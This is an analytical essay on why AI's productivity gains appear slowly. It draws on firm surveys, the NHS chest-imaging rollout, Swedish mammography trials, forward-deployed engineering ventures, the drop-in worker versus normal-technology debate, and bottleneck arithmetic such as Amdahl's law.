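Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects delays and quality improvements that customers have not yet paid for. If an insurer's lawyers finish their contracts a day earlier, the finance director will notice, but revenue may not change until the firm takes on more business. The executives might equally have overestimated the gains, since they had approved the spending and a quick contract is easier to remember than the time staff spent checking it. Hazan cites a study by the software company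 Workday, which found that 37 to 40 per cent of the time AI saved went on reviewing and correcting its output.

Unlike Aldasoro and colleagues, Baslandze and colleagues found that capital deepening explained only a small part of the gains. The two studies cover different years and technology. Many American firms, especially small ones, now buy AI by subscription, which appears in their accounts as a running cost rather than as capital. A column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, compares this to renting intangible capital from the supplier. If a firm can rent some of the complements along with the model, it may need to build fewer of its own and have a smaller dip.

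The unexplained remainder, which Baslandze and colleagues call revenue-based total factor productivity, could therefore include real improvements in efficiency, higher prices, or training and redesign that the firm paid for but did not record as investment. The gains were largest at firms that had bought AI to develop products or reach customers rather than mainly to cut costs, and developing new products tends to need more co-invention than writing emails faster. But executives whose firms were already expanding may have been more likely to give those reasons for buying AI.

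### Complements or good management?

Well-run firms seem to account for some of the pattern. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026), an OECD study of 15 countries, found that firms using AI were usually more productive than others, but that differences in skills and existing technology explained part of their lead. Blandin, Deming and colleagues (2026) found that AI adoption in the United States and Europe was closely associated with how firms managed their staff and whether they encouraged workers to use it. Good managers appear more likely to buy AI, to prepare for it and to have had productive firms before adopting it.

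Complements can still matter, because skilled staff and organised data are complements themselves, and removing their influence from the comparison may also remove part of the way AI raises productivity. For example, an insurer might be able to use a claims model only because it digitised its records in 2018. Attributing the whole improvement to the digital records would make AI look useless, while ignoring the records would make AI look better than it would be at most other insurers.

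Complements probably cause some of the additional gain, but existing studies don't show how much. The evidence for a causal effect is strongest where researchers followed changes inside firms, as in the American factories, and such an effect fits what happened with electric motors and computers. There is only weak support for any particular figure, such as 5.9 per cent for a point of training. An AI supplier could get a much better estimate fairly cheaply by offering free training or help with integration to a random half of its new customers and comparing their output with that of the other half two years later.

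### Have the gains reached national productivity?

In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who developed the J-curve model, claimed that American productivity had grown by 2.7 per cent in 2025, twice the average rate of the previous ten years. He credited the emerging effects of investment in AI (heise online, *Economically significant*). If he is right, his model implies that the economy is starting to leave the low part of the curve.

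Others saw little sign of this. Hazan quotes Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, as saying in 2025 that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data." Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said in early 2026 that AI investment had added "basically zero" to American growth in 2025, but he was talking about spending on AI, not about how much more its users produced. His remark does not contradict Brynjolfsson's, because a country could gain from using data centres even if it gained nothing from building them.

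The national data are consistent with both views. Hazan reports an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that, about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American labour productivity was 1.9 per cent above its pre-pandemic trend. That is about 0.7 extra percentage points a year, which is substantial if AI caused it. But firms also changed in other ways after the pandemic, and output per worker can rise for a year or two because firms sell more before they hire.

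By Hazan's account, Bontadini, Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio attribute about half of American labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2024 to software and AI together, along with half of the most recent acceleration. Growth averaged 2 per cent a year over that period. This suggests that digital investment matters a great deal, but "software and AI" includes payroll systems and booking sites as well as language models, and the period starts five years before ChatGPT's release.

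If AI caused the acceleration, productivity growth should have sped up most in the industries that use AI most. Blandin and colleagues found faster productivity growth in industries with more AI adoption, but they do not claim that AI caused it. Software companies, for example, adopted AI early and may have had other reasons to grow quickly.

The executives' answers offer a rough check on the size of Brynjolfsson's claim. If productivity growth doubled to 2.7 per cent, it rose by about 1.35 percentage points. Baslandze and colleagues used revenue figures to calculate gains of 0.4 to 0.8 per cent in 2025. Even if every firm in the country had gained that much, AI would explain only 30 to 60 per cent of the increase. The executives' impression of a 1.8 per cent gain would explain all of it, so AI's share of the increase depends partly on whether their impressions or their revenue figures are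 more accurate.

Forecasts differ even more. Hazan reports that Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity by a total of about 0.53 per cent over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect it to add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth every year. They got this range by assuming that AI would raise productivity growth about as much as computing or electricity did. Baslandze and colleagues note that Aghion and Bunel got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year when they instead added up AI's effects on individual tasks. The comparison with electricity assumes that firms will reorganise on a similar scale.

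The finance executives expected their revenue-based gains to roughly double in 2026, to more than 2 per cent in finance and other high-skill services. If they were right, the speed-up in the full-year figures should be largest in those industries. If the speed-up were just as strong in construction, it would be harder to attribute to AI.

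## What does integration work consist of, and who does it?

A programme in English hospitals shows what people do during the slow part of adoption. In July 2023, NHS England, which oversees the country's public health service, launched a £21 million fund for AI that helps staff read chest X-rays and CT scans. Twelve regional imaging networks were to choose tools for 66 hospital trusts, the organisations that run the hospitals, and the first hospitals were due to start using them that December. No hospital began using the AI on patients until May 2024, and 43 of the 66 trusts were using it by June 2025. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025), a study of the programme, draws on interviews with 51 people involved, observations of 57 meetings and other activities, and 166 documents.

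The tools already existed, and every supplier had to meet national rules on medical devices and data protection before it could bid. Almost every other part of the deployment contributed to the delay.

### From pilot to routine use

NHS England had chosen the general task, but each network had to decide which scans the AI would examine, which patients to include and who would see the results. Each panel of radiologists, technical staff and managers compared four to nine bids, and some members did not think they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Losing suppliers disputed decisions, sometimes with legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts. Contracts were due in November 2023, but those in the three networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied most closely were signed in March, May and September 2024.

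Costa (2026) argues in *The Deployment Wall*, a paper based partly on experience of installing AI for large companies, that assembling usable data often takes more effort than anything else. The hospitals had easier access to data than most companies, because they already store their scans digitally, but they had difficulty measuring results. NHS England would not release money until they supplied figures on their performance before the AI arrived, and many of those figures were spread across separate systems.

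The AI also had to exchange information with the software that stores scans and the software that manages radiologists' work. Trusts had bought these from different suppliers, so engineers often had to connect the AI separately at each trust, even when a whole network had chosen the same AI tool. One network had standardised its systems beforehand and avoided this. Another standardised them during the programme, which may help with its next AI tool but delayed this one.

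Each trust then had to approve the tool's safety and its handling of patient data. Many trusts would not or could not process forms that differed from their own, and some committees met so rarely that finished paperwork had to wait. At an insurer, permissions would also cover which records each employee can see. A claims model that can search every record might show a handler a colleague's medical claim unless engineers apply the insurer's existing access rules to the model.

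Project teams tested the AI on old scans, and then in "shadow mode", in which it processed new scans without affecting anyone's care. A developer's test results can't replace this step, because a hospital's scanners and patients may differ from those in the developer's tests. An insurer could also test a model on last year's claims, but only if it knows which of them its staff settled correctly.

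Some cases need special handling, such as those where the AI and the radiologist disagree. In the English programme, staff had to finish their own reading before looking at the AI's, and their judgement took precedence. These rules settle disagreements easily but limit how much of the radiologist's time the AI can save.

In most of the networks studied, suppliers trained a few clinicians, who were then expected to teach their colleagues. One hospital realised it could not stop untrained staff from seeing the AI's results, because its system did not restrict access by individual user. It decided to keep a log of who had been trained, which would be much harder in a busy emergency department. Senior doctors also wanted to know who would be responsible if a condition was missed, but the training did not address this.

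The table gives a rough division between what another hospital could reuse and what it would have to do again.

| Step | What the next hospital can reuse | What it must do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Specifications and questions for suppliers | Decide which patients and staff to include |
| Getting data | Definitions of what to measure | Find and link its own figures |
| Connecting systems | The connection, if its software is the same | A new connection, if its software differs |
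| Setting permissions | National approval and draft risk assessments | Get local approval and set access rules |
| Testing | The method and testing software | Run tests on its own scans |
| Handling exceptions | Standard codes for urgent findings | Decide who acts on them |
| Training | Course materials | Release staff from other work |
| Changing who decides | Evidence from trials | Get its own clinicians to agree |

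Much of the work in the last column exists because hospitals differ from one another, and would be needed for almost any new software. Interviewees thought a dedicated project manager made an important difference. Without one, healthcare staff often did the job on top of their usual work.

### Do 95 per cent of corporate AI pilots fail?

A widely repeated figure suggests that companies do far worse than these hospitals. In August 2025, Estrada (2025) reported in *Fortune* that about 5 per cent of AI pilots led to rapid revenue growth and that the vast majority stalled. Headlines turned this into the claim that 95 per cent of pilots fail.

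*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) is a report from Project NANDA, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops ways for AI agents to work together. Challapally and colleagues interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. Their summary states that 95 per cent of organisations were getting "zero return", and the underlying figures are shares of organisations, not of pilots.

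| Type of AI | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

Four-fifths of the organisations never piloted a task-specific tool. Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that about a quarter of the organisations that piloted one succeeded. About four in five of those that piloted a general chatbot succeeded.

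The definition of success was also demanding. Users or executives had to report a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that broke even or helped a little would count as a failure. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, pointing out that "unsuccessful" therefore did not mean "zero returns".

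In an appendix, Challapally and colleagues define success differently, as deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and explain that they measured returns six months after the pilot. They acknowledge that six months may be too short for complex systems, and large companies in the same report took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use. The English hospital programme would have had no successes on a similar timetable, because no hospital was using the AI on patients six months after the programme launched.

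The sample is too small for a precise estimate. Five per cent of 52 organisations is two or three. If three succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 16 per cent. If ten ran pilots and three of those succeeded, the rate among organisations with pilots could be from about 7 to 65 per cent. Both ranges assume a random sample, but this one depended on who agreed to talk.

Challapally and colleagues also found that tools built with outside partners reached deployment about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for tools built in-house. No mix of those rates could average 5 per cent, or even 25 per cent, so "deployment" here must mean something less demanding than "successfully implemented". They warn that the companies that chose partners may have differed in other ways, so these figures do not show that buying is better than building. Wiblin adds that the report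 recommends AI agents with memory, the kind of technology Challapally and colleagues were developing.

Estrada's article misreported the sample as 150 interviews and 350 survey responses, and Costa repeated the error a year later. Costa describes deployment as six stages and argues that moderate losses at each would leave only a few surviving projects. That is true if 60 per cent of projects pass each stage, since only about 5 per cent would survive all six. But if 80 per cent pass each stage, 26 per cent survive, so the same model fits a success rate of one in four just as well.

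Other estimates vary widely. Fortune (2025) reports that the consulting firm Capgemini found in 2023 that 88 per cent of AI pilots never reached production, and that S&P Global found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42 per cent of generative AI pilots. Many pilots clearly stop before routine use, but there is no reliable overall rate. A pilot is supposed to show whether a project is worth continuing, so stopping is not always a failure.

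### Software, breast screening and driverless taxis

Integration is relatively easy in software development. An AI coding tool can read a whole project as soon as it has permission, because the project is text on a computer. Many companies also have automated tests, which quickly show whether a change has broken something, and records of earlier versions, which let programmers undo it. Programmers created these tests and records for their own use long before language models existed, so integration is easier partly because companies had already made the complementary investment. It is harder at companies that have few tests or whose AI can make changes that are hard to reverse, such as deleting customer records.

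In medical imaging, mistakes can be fatal, and a patient may not discover them for years. Swedish breast screening shows what is needed to change the division of work safely. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a trial called MASAI, an AI model scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas in the images.

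According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90 per cent of examinations went to a single reader. That works out to about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a fall of 45 per cent, close to the 44 per cent the trial reported. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it.

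The main risk was that a single reader would miss cancers that then appeared before the next screening. To measure this, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI, starting in April 2021. They had to wait two years after screening to see which cancers had been missed, and published the results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

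Such cancers occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 of every 1,000 screened without it. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent with AI, and it did so, because the margin of error extended only to an 18 per cent increase. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and did not produce more false alarms.

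Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that many Swedish regions have started to use the method, and that there is "a rather low bar to get started" because they only need to connect the AI to existing systems. The English hospitals found this connection harder. Swedish regions also have trial results to justify changing who reads which scans, while staff in England had to complete their own readings as before. In the insurer's table, most of the English deployments would be closer to adding a model to the old process, while the Swedish trial tested a redesigned process.

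Other screening services can't always copy the Swedish design. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the German programme and many others require two independent radiologists. The savings may also be smaller than they look. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, found that halving the number of readings would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload. Each reading takes just 30 to 60 seconds, and radiologists have many other duties.

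A redesign can also create work elsewhere. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated the effect of replacing one of two readers with AI. Ordinary human readings fell by 46 per cent, but extra readings to settle disagreements rose by 60 per cent. Total reading time still fell by about a third. But in some services, radiographers can do ordinary readings and not the extra ones, so part of the work would move to doctors.

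Integration work continues after the AI is running. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in the Swedish trial with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent. That is probably an improvement, but a new version may also change which women get a second reader, so a screening service should check it before updating.

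Driverless taxis need new work in each city. A company such as Waymo can copy its driving software to another city immediately, but it must also map the streets, test its cars there, obtain any permits it needs, open depots for charging and cleaning, and teach police and fire crews how to deal with the cars. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020, but did not open it to everyone in San Francisco until 2024. Later launches can go faster as the software and the company's routines improve, but each city still needs its own depots and training for police and fire crews. Waymo develops, integrates and deploys the system itself, so poor coordination between separate companies can't explain this local work.

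### Who is paying for integration?

Until recently, companies mostly did their own integration or hired consultants. In 2026 several large AI suppliers set up businesses to do it for them. These businesses are built around forward-deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's organisation to integrate the supplier's technology into the customer's systems. In the figures below, the funding for Anthropic's venture comes from Fortune (2026), and the size of the workforce at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, comes from Quartz (2026). The other figures come from announcements by OpenAI (2026), Amazon and Microsoft.

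| Supplier | Announced | Money committed | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs | 4 May | About $1.5 billion | Not given |
| OpenAI Deployment Company | 11 May | More than $4 billion | About 150 to start |
| AWS Forward Deployed Engineering | 30 June | $1 billion | Thousands |
| Microsoft Frontier Company | 2 July | $2.5 billion | 6,000 |

These sums come to about $9 billion, but they cover different things. OpenAI will spend some of its money buying other firms, starting with Tomoro, a consultancy that employs the 150 specialists. Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026) reports that the AWS figure includes credits for customers and money for partners. Directions on Microsoft (2026) says the Frontier Company appears to be a makeover of Microsoft's existing consulting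 units, and it is unclear whether the $2.5 billion is new money. The announcements also leave out the fees customers will pay and the time their own employees will spend.

OpenAI's engineers will typically look for the most valuable uses, choose a few processes with the customer's managers, and then connect the models to the customer's data, tools and controls. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a group of medical practices, where engineers would work with clinicians and IT staff to build tools for paperwork such as medical coding and insurance approvals. The new company is aimed at medium-sized organisations, including community banks and regional health systems, which lack the staff to do this themselves.

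Like Detroit Edison, which lent motors and engineers to factories in 1905, these suppliers have a product to sell once the customer's systems can use it. They also want a share of the large market for services. Fortune reports that companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar on software.

Consultancies are now the suppliers' partners as well as their competitors. Accenture, Deloitte and PwC lead much of the work of installing Anthropic's models at the largest companies. Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey have invested in OpenAI's venture. Pinapala's *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners* describes how AWS is also building specialist teams inside consulting firms.

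Rijo (2026) reports in *Forward-deployed engineer* that advertisements for these engineers on the jobs site Indeed rose by more than 800 per cent in nine months of 2025. Very few advertisements used the title before, so the increase shows fast growth but not how many jobs there are. Some companies have also given the title to people they would previously have called technical consultants.

Project length limits how many companies these engineers can reach. Quartz reports that AWS will send five or six engineers to each customer for about 45 days, although Amazon promises in its announcement to cut deployments "from months to days". Even with no gaps between 45-day projects, a thousand engineers could complete only about 1,500 a year. The United States has tens of thousands of firms with 250 or more employees, many of which have dozens of processes they might redesign. Integration of this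 kind can reach large and some medium-sized companies, but not businesses with only a few employees.

### A temporary stage or a lasting cost?

Mahesh Kumar, the marketing chief of the data company Acceldata, argues in TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?* that heavy demand for these engineers is a sign of an immature industry. He thinks suppliers should turn what they learn from each customer into reusable connections, tests and product features, and should need fewer such engineers as a result.

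The data-analysis company Palantir, where the role originated, has partly followed this path. Orosz (2025), in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*, reports that until 2016 Palantir had more forward-deployed engineers than ordinary software engineers. According to Rijo, Foundry, a product Palantir launched that year, absorbed much of the forward-deployed engineers' custom work, and many of them moved back into product development. But Palantir still hires forward-deployed engineers and expects them to spend about a quarter of their time with customers.

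Suppose the first deployment of a system takes 200 days of work. Of these, 120 produce things the supplier can reuse, and 80 go on local work that has to be repeated for each customer, on its own data, approvals and training. The average is then 92 days per customer over ten customers and about 81 over a hundred. It can't fall below 80 unless the local work shrinks. That could happen if customers became more alike, as in the English network that had standardised its systems, or if AI agents did some of the local work.

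Upkeep is another lasting cost, since models, rules and customers' processes change. Amazon says its customers will be "self-sufficient" when its engineers leave, with their own trained staff and documentation. If so, the cost of upkeep will move from the supplier to the customer.

The evidence supports parts of both views. Suppliers can probably make their share of the work much smaller, especially in fields such as software, where customers already have similar tools. The local share is likely to last longer where organisations differ and mistakes are hard to reverse. The number of forward-deployed engineers can't show which share is larger, because cheaper deployments could attract so many new customers that suppliers need more engineers in total.

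A more useful measure would be the number of working days similar deployments take for a supplier's first, tenth and hundredth customer. It should include days worked by the customer's staff, because a supplier can also shorten a project by leaving more of the work to them.

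## Will more capable AI do its own integration?

An insurer can hire a claims handler without first redesigning its claims department, because the new handler learns the forms, asks colleagues about odd cases and finds out which rules matter in practice. The English hospitals needed so much integration work partly because their AI could do none of this. An AI that could learn this way might join a firm much as a person does and do much of the remaining integration itself.

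### The case for a drop-in worker

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that AI would soon change from a tool into something like "drop-in remote worker replacements". He imagined an agent that joins a company, reads its messages, uses its ordinary software and works alone on a project for weeks. He accepted that earlier models took a lot of tedious work to integrate, but thought drop-in workers might arrive before firms had finished that work, which would make the economic value of AI jump. If he is right, some firms are now paying for integration they will soon not need, which is an extreme case of the argument for waiting.

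The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks missing abilities also explain why AI has spread slowly so far. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) dismisses talk of slow diffusion as "cope", an excuse for models that cannot yet do most jobs. Firms hire people all the time, even though good candidates are hard to identify and a bad hire is expensive. He argues that an AI with human abilities would be easier to hire than a person, because it could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes, and the firm could copy one that had already proved itself. Patel quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants join an economy immediately.

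Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model for this. Patel objects that another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that every job is full of small tasks like this. People are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for each task. On this view, much of today's integration work makes up for AI's inability to learn on the job. Patel expected progress soon, but thought AI might need another five to ten years to learn as well as people do.

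Some people at AI companies were more optimistic. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that learning on the job might be less difficult for AI than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that the problem would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026.

The comparison with immigrants supports Patel less than it seems to, because people who can do a job often have to wait for permission to do it. A surgeon who moves abroad may be able to operate on the first day, but usually has to wait until a medical regulator accepts their qualifications. Ordinary employees also get authority gradually. An insurer might let a new claims handler approve small payments after a month and large ones after a year. Similarly, a very capable AI might learn the job in an afternoon but still have to wait for approval to do it.

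Patel also argues from revenue that the models are not yet good enough. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he reasons that firms would pay trillions for an AI that could replace them, yet AI companies earn a tiny fraction of that. But firms would also spend little if the models were good enough and the firms had not yet reorganised, so we can't tell from revenue which explanation is right.

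### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for slow diffusion in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They divide the path from invention to economic effect into four stages: better models, useful products, early adoption, and adaptation. In slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives each stage its own speed limit. Developers have to make products reliable and safe, users have to learn to work with them, and organisations, laws and social norms have to adapt.

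Testing is slowest where mistakes are serious. Prospect, a British magazine, describes two examples. AI systems that predict conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have often failed in real hospitals. Self-driving cars have taken much longer than their makers expected because so many unusual things happen on roads. More intelligence would help in both cases, but somebody would still have to test how the system performs outside the laboratory.

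In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) explains why a higher test score may not remove the need for checking. Suppose an AI agent settles 70 per cent of an insurer's test claims correctly. If it always fails on the same kinds of claim, such as those with handwritten forms, the insurer can give those to its staff and automate the rest. If it might fail on any claim, its staff have to check every claim. Narayanan reports that the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability, which includes this kind of consistency, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

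Organisations can also be slow to adopt new technology even when the benefits are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology. They add that earlier technologies have already sped up the easy parts of many jobs. AI therefore often speeds up a step that was not causing the delay, while regulation or another outside constraint keeps the slow step from being sped up.

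Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the guide partly because readers had misunderstood the word "normal". They expect AI to change the economy profoundly, as electricity did, and they do not expect models to stop improving. They claim that the effects will take decades even if models improve quickly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind. Only evidence about how organisations use AI can count against this claim, so it is slow to test. They accept that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and think this more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself.

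Narayanan and Kapoor's position is also partly a recommendation. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), they argue that even if AI could safely work without supervision, societies could use laws and shared norms to keep people accountable for its work. But a forecast has to allow for societies choosing not to, since competition might lead firms and governments to drop requirements they could have kept.

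Narayanan compares using AI as a drop-in worker with replacing a factory's steam engine with electric power, which gained owners little until they reorganised. The comparison has a weakness, because fuel was at most about 3 per cent of a factory's costs, while pay is often the largest cost in a claims department or a law firm. An AI that did the same work in the same way for a tenth of the cost would save a lot of money without any redesign. The history of electricity is therefore a better guide to AI as a tool than to AI that could replace a worker.

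The blogger oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the effects of AI may be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. A slow start fits both forecasts, since drop-in workers would have little effect until they existed.

Amodei's position is between the two. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he expected models to match Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. But his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists things that intelligence alone cannot speed up much, including experiments on living organisms, missing data and legal constraints. He thought AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. In an interview with Patel in February 2026, he described the spread of AI through the economy as very fast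 but not instant. Start-ups can adopt a new tool months before large companies, which need approval from their lawyers and security staff.

### How much do a few slow steps matter?

Suppose a job has ten steps that take a day each, and AI makes eight of them 100 times faster but leaves the other two unchanged. The eight steps now take 0.08 days altogether and the other two still take two days. The whole job takes 2.08 days instead of ten, so it is only 4.8 times faster.

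Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s),

where p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that part becomes. However large s gets, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 5 in this example.

| What changes | Average time (days) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Eight steps become 100 times faster | 2.08 | 4.8 |
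| The same eight become 1,000 times faster | 2.008 | 5.0 |
| Eight become 100 times faster, and the other two happen at the same time | 1.08 | 9.3 |
| Eight become 100 times faster, one slow step disappears and one case in ten needs the other | 0.18 | 56 |

Making the AI ten times faster again saves less than two hours, far less than changing the slow steps. The last row could describe an insurer that stopped asking a supervisor to approve simple claims and dropped a duplicate check. The calculation therefore counts against large gains only if the process stays the same. Better AI also makes redesign more attractive, because one day of approval was a tenth of the original process but is nearly half of it once AI has sped up the other steps. However, some slow steps exist to prevent mistakes, and a firm that removes them may work faster but make more errors.

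The formula covers how long each case takes, but supervisors' time can separately limit how many cases the insurer settles. If the supervisors were already busy all day, the insurer cannot settle more claims than before, and the extra claims will wait in a queue. It could move handlers into approval work if they are qualified.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for bottlenecks like these in software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared each new user of an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. With all three, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code, saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes, and made 2.5 times as many requests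 to add changes to a project, but published only 1.3 times as many releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by estimating how easily AI's output can replace the human effort needed at the next stage. Their estimate of this "elasticity of substitution" is 0.25, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. For a simple version of their model, let X be the amount of code, H the human effort spent on reviewing it, and Y the finished software. With equal weights, which are invented here,

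Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If code (X) and review (H) both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling code alone raises Y to 1.21, and even unlimited code raises it only to 1.26 if review stays at 1. Doubling both raises Y to 2.

The real figures probably exaggerate the bottleneck somewhat. AI may write more lines than a person would for the same job, so part of the drop from 17.3 to 2.8 may not be due to slow reviewers. The study also leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use, and measures quality only indirectly. But there were 2.5 times as many requests and only 1.3 times as many releases, and that gap does not depend on counting lines.

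The bottleneck has also eased a little. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for all three generations of tools, and Demirer and colleagues found signs that the newer agents help with later stages as well as coding. However, in four large app marketplaces they found more new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. Faster production may have moved some of the delay to customers, who still have to find an app and want it.

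Narayanan and Kapoor describe software work as a sandwich in which developers decide what to build, execute the plan, and deliver something for which they are accountable. AI mainly speeds up the middle layer. They cite a 2019 paper which found that developers spent between 9 and 61 per cent of their time coding, depending on the study. If AI makes coding 100 times faster and changes nothing else, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1.1 times at the low end and 2.5 times at the high end. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will keep the outer layers, because whenever AI takes over one decision, people move on to harder ones. That may be true of the profession as a whole, but AI could still take over particular approvals or meetings.

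### Could new firms avoid the old steps?

A new firm can design its work around AI from the start, as factory owners did with electric motors in the 1920s. It has no old claims system to connect and no established managers who would lose authority. Will Larson, who wrote about AI adoption at the credit-card company Imprint, thinks adoption needs knowledge of the problem, experience with AI tools and ordinary IT skills (quoted in Willison, 2026). In a young company, one or two people may have all three, whereas a large company needs three departments to work together.

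Investors are also trying to create such firms by buying ordinary businesses, such as dental practices and accounting firms, and rebuilding them around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe these "AI rollups" and think it is too early to tell whether they will work.

New firms do not have to reorganise, but they still need outside approval. A new insurer needs a licence, enough capital to pay claims, and customers who trust it. It also lacks the old claims records that an established insurer can use to test its model. Replacing old firms also takes time. If AI-based insurers start with 1 per cent of the market and double their share every two years, they will reach half of it after about 11 years. If they double it every year, they will need less than six. Either would be quick for insurance, but much slower than the release of new models. Competition can have an effect sooner if established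 insurers change their processes because they expect to lose customers.

### What happened inside the AI companies?

If AI can do its own integration anywhere, it should be able to do so at the companies that make it. Their staff understand the models, most of their work is already done on computers, and they need few outside approvals to use AI in research.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without help. The estimated success rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code that serves models to users.

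Doubling the success rate can much more than double the benefit. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is useless. If the agent succeeds 23 per cent of the time, using it saves an average of 11 minutes per task. At 46 per cent, it saves 53 minutes. Greater ability can make AI much more useful without any reorganisation, which fits Patel's argument that missing abilities have held it back. But researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the 46 per cent does not apply to all their work, and even on the tasks they chose, the agents failed more than half the time.

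OpenAI's researchers also had an unusual amount of computing power. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Few insurers would spend that much on a claims handler. Prices may fall quickly, but for now some of the most capable agents could be too expensive for ordinary jobs even if they needed no integration.

Google DeepMind reported a different result in October 2026. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article in Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the long-term trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. One would expect these results if writing code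 was not the main constraint.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, gave a different impression in an interview published at the end of November. According to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, in The News International, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two accounts may be compatible. Sarma and colleagues note that more automation might be needed to keep AI progress at its existing pace, for instance if improvements become harder to find. AI could then contribute a great deal without making progress any faster. Kavukcuoglu might also have been describing more recent work than the earlier figures cover, or describing AI's contribution more favourably. The October report gives more detail, so it is better evidence on whether there was a speed-up, but it can't show how slow progress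 would have been without AI.

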